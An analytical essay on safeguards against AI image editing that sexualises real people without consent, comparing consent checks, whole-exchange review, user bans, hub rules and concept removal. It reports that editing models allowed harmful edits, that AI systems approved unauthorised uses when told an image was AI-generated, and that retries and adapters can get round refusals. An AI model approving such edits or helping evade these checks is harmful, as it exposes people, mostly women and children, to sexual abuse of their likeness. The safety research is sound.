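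Missed abuse and wrongful refusals often harm the same group. Women are most of the targets of likeness abuse, and a stricter nudity filter is likely to refuse women who edit pictures of themselves. A filter that measures only bare skin can't distinguish a woman editing her own beach photograph from a stranger editing it.

### Consent checks on photographs

No single safeguard covers everything in the public records.

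| Safeguard | What it can reduce | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent checks | Edits of real people on hosted services | Editing at home; false claims of consent |
| Judging the whole exchange | Edits that look harmless in isolation | Steps that people carry out on different services |
| Limits on repeat requesters | Abuse from the busiest accounts | People who ask once; people who return with new accounts |
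| Hub rules on models of real people | Public supply of adapters | Existing copies; editors that need only one photograph |
| Removing sexual concepts from base models | Nudity from a model's default version | Adapters that restore it; abuse without nudity |

Consent checks address the basic wrong, which is that someone else decides what to do with a person's image. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases, though that partly reflects what journalists and regulators choose to report. In one case, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had never used the app, so their own settings could not have protected them.

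Jiao and colleagues go too far in concluding that controls on users can't reach such cases. The app's users were pupils, and an effective age limit might have stopped some of them. A consent check could stop pupils and also adults, whom an age limit wouldn't stop.

In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested whether five AI systems would respect a record of consent. Each system received a portrait of one researcher, a proposed use such as an advertisement, and a record of whether the researcher had agreed. When given an explicit rule that the use needed valid permission, the systems approved all 60 authorised requests and none of the 540 unauthorised ones. Without the rule, they complied with 12 of 75 unauthorised requests.

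The systems wrongly approved more requests when Ren added information about where the picture came from. With the rule in force but no consent on record, they approved none of 29 requests. When a note described the picture's origin, they approved 5 of 30, and when the note also named the requester as the picture's copyright holder, they approved 8 of 30. All 13 wrongful approvals involved an AI-generated portrait of the researcher. A consent rule therefore needs to explicitly cover AI-generated pictures of real people. Otherwise someone could edit a photograph once and claim that the rule no longer applies.

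The study shows that the rule can work when a consent record exists, but it involved one person and no sexual requests, and the systems wrote decisions and captions without editing any pictures. Most photographs have no consent record. Requiring one for every edit would stop people from brightening a family picture, so a service should require it only for edits that sexualise or degrade someone, and refuse those edits by default. On a social network, the service could at least ask the person who posted the photograph. That would protect people who post their own pictures, but not someone whose ex-partner posted one.

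### Judging the whole exchange

A consent check works only if the service can identify which edits need one. The editors that Yang and colleagues tested relied heavily on the text instruction to decide what to allow. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, so the picture made almost no difference. It allowed 76% of edits to unsafe pictures when the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the quality.

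To detect likeness abuse, a service would do better to compare the uploaded picture with the result than to check the picture or the text alone. The picture is usually an ordinary photograph, so even a perfect check of it would fail. The text can be ordinary too, as in the Grok requests that transferred a costume from a second image. If the result shows the person wearing much less or moved into a sexual pose, the edit needs consent, whatever the prompt was. The comparison would also avoid flagging someone who removes a passer-by from her own swimsuit photograph, since her clothing doesn't change.

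Evidence on removal supports making these checks before publication. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to quick removal. If removal is this unreliable, most of the protection has to come before publication.

Checks of this kind depend on a company running them. Yang and colleagues tested one of Alibaba's Qwen editing models through the company's service and on their own computer. The service blocked only 7.2% of harmful instructions, and the downloaded model blocked none.

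### Limits on repeat requesters

Limiting repeat requesters matters partly because people can keep trying until something works. If Gemini had an independent 13% chance of allowing each harmful edit, half the people who tried five times would get at least one picture. In practice success depends on the wording, so each retry also lets a user learn which kind of wording works. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another in a third of cases, though a moderation tool had given both the same risk score.

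Bans can't prevent anyone's first abusive request, but the owners of some of the busiest accounts might find them fairly hard to evade. CIR found that only six of the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample had joined X in 2025, so most were established accounts that their owners might not want to lose. It also points out that payment details make it harder for a banned user to return.

Counting unconfirmed flags can get harmless users banned. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a photographer who makes 200 harmless edits can expect four flags, so a "three strikes" rule would probably ban her. Confirmed cases are a much safer basis for restricting users. If 30% of later requests from users with a confirmed case are abusive, 95% of the imaginary filter's flags for that group are correct, so a service can reasonably apply stricter rules to those users. Fontana and colleagues also suggest looking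 for repeated targeting of the same person, which could reveal a campaign in which each participant makes only one request.

### Model hubs and base models

Hub rules work best when moderators can apply them without guessing what an uploader wants. A ban on models with a stated sexual purpose would have missed almost all of Civitai's "Celebrity" models, since few had an explicit tag. A rule that requires the depicted person's consent would apply whatever the stated purpose. It would also remove some harmless fan art and satire, so a hub could allow exceptions for drawings that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

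Even if a hub enforces such a rule, the models can reappear elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. Sharing digital fingerprints of removed files would help other hubs find exact copies. Neither measure protects people from editing tools that need only one photograph, which are the greater risk for anyone who isn't famous.

Developers can also try to remove sexual concepts from the base model, the version others build on. Chen and colleagues compared 13 methods of three kinds. Some clean the training pictures and retrain the model, some adjust a finished model so that it no longer links certain words to nudity, and some steer each picture away from nudity during generation. Steering takes little compute, but users may easily avoid it. Methods that removed more unsafe content also tended to lower the quality of other pictures.

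Adapters can undo much of this removal. If removal changes the model's table of numbers from *W* to *W* − *E*, an adapter adds its own *BA*, giving *W* − *E* + *BA*. Training the adapter on sexual pictures may produce a *BA* that largely replaces the missing *E*. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned by hobbyists were particularly prone to produce explicit images.

Removal can still be worthwhile where most users stay with the default version, because plain requests will fail and many casual users won't look for an adapter. But it is an imprecise way to prevent likeness abuse, because it takes lawful nudity away from artists while the model can still put a stranger into a transparent dress or a humiliating costume.

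### What a low rate doesn't prove

A low rate of misuse may mean only that existing safeguards work, which is a serious problem for any rate that counts finished pictures. Suppose the imaginary filter is running and 0.1% of published pictures are abusive. About 1.9% of requests would then be abusive, and turning the filter off would raise the rate in published pictures nineteenfold even if nobody changed their behaviour. A low rate is therefore no reason to remove a safeguard. Services should log and report both what they refuse and what they produce.

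Past demand may also be a poor guide once a product changes. Earlier records would not have predicted the surge in Grok's images around New Year 2026. A company can limit the damage by releasing a new editing feature to a small share of users, reading a random sample of edits each day, and deciding beforehand what abuse rate would stop the release. If 3% of edits are abusive, reviewers should find about 30 cases in a sample of 1,000. Later users may differ from the first ones, so the company needs to keep sampling as it expands the release.

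The strongest objection is that the worst misuse may never appear in public logs. If reviewers read 1.8 million prompts and found no example of a given misuse, the true rate in that population could still be as high as about 1.7 per million. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a year could receive about 1,700 such requests. This upper limit assumes that the reviewers would recognise every case and that people behave the same way in private.

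Rare but severe events raise a similar problem outside image abuse. Raza argues that political deepfake videos didn't cause the predicted catastrophe, citing the lack of any documented case of one changing the result of a major election in 2024. That is a good reason to move some research towards intimate images and voice scams, but it is weaker evidence that the political threat is small. If each of five elections had carried a 10% risk of such a case, there would still have been a 59% chance of seeing none.

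Developers should use public datasets to raise the priority of a severe category of misuse, but not to lower it. For sexual images of children, hotline and police reports and victims' accounts are better guides.
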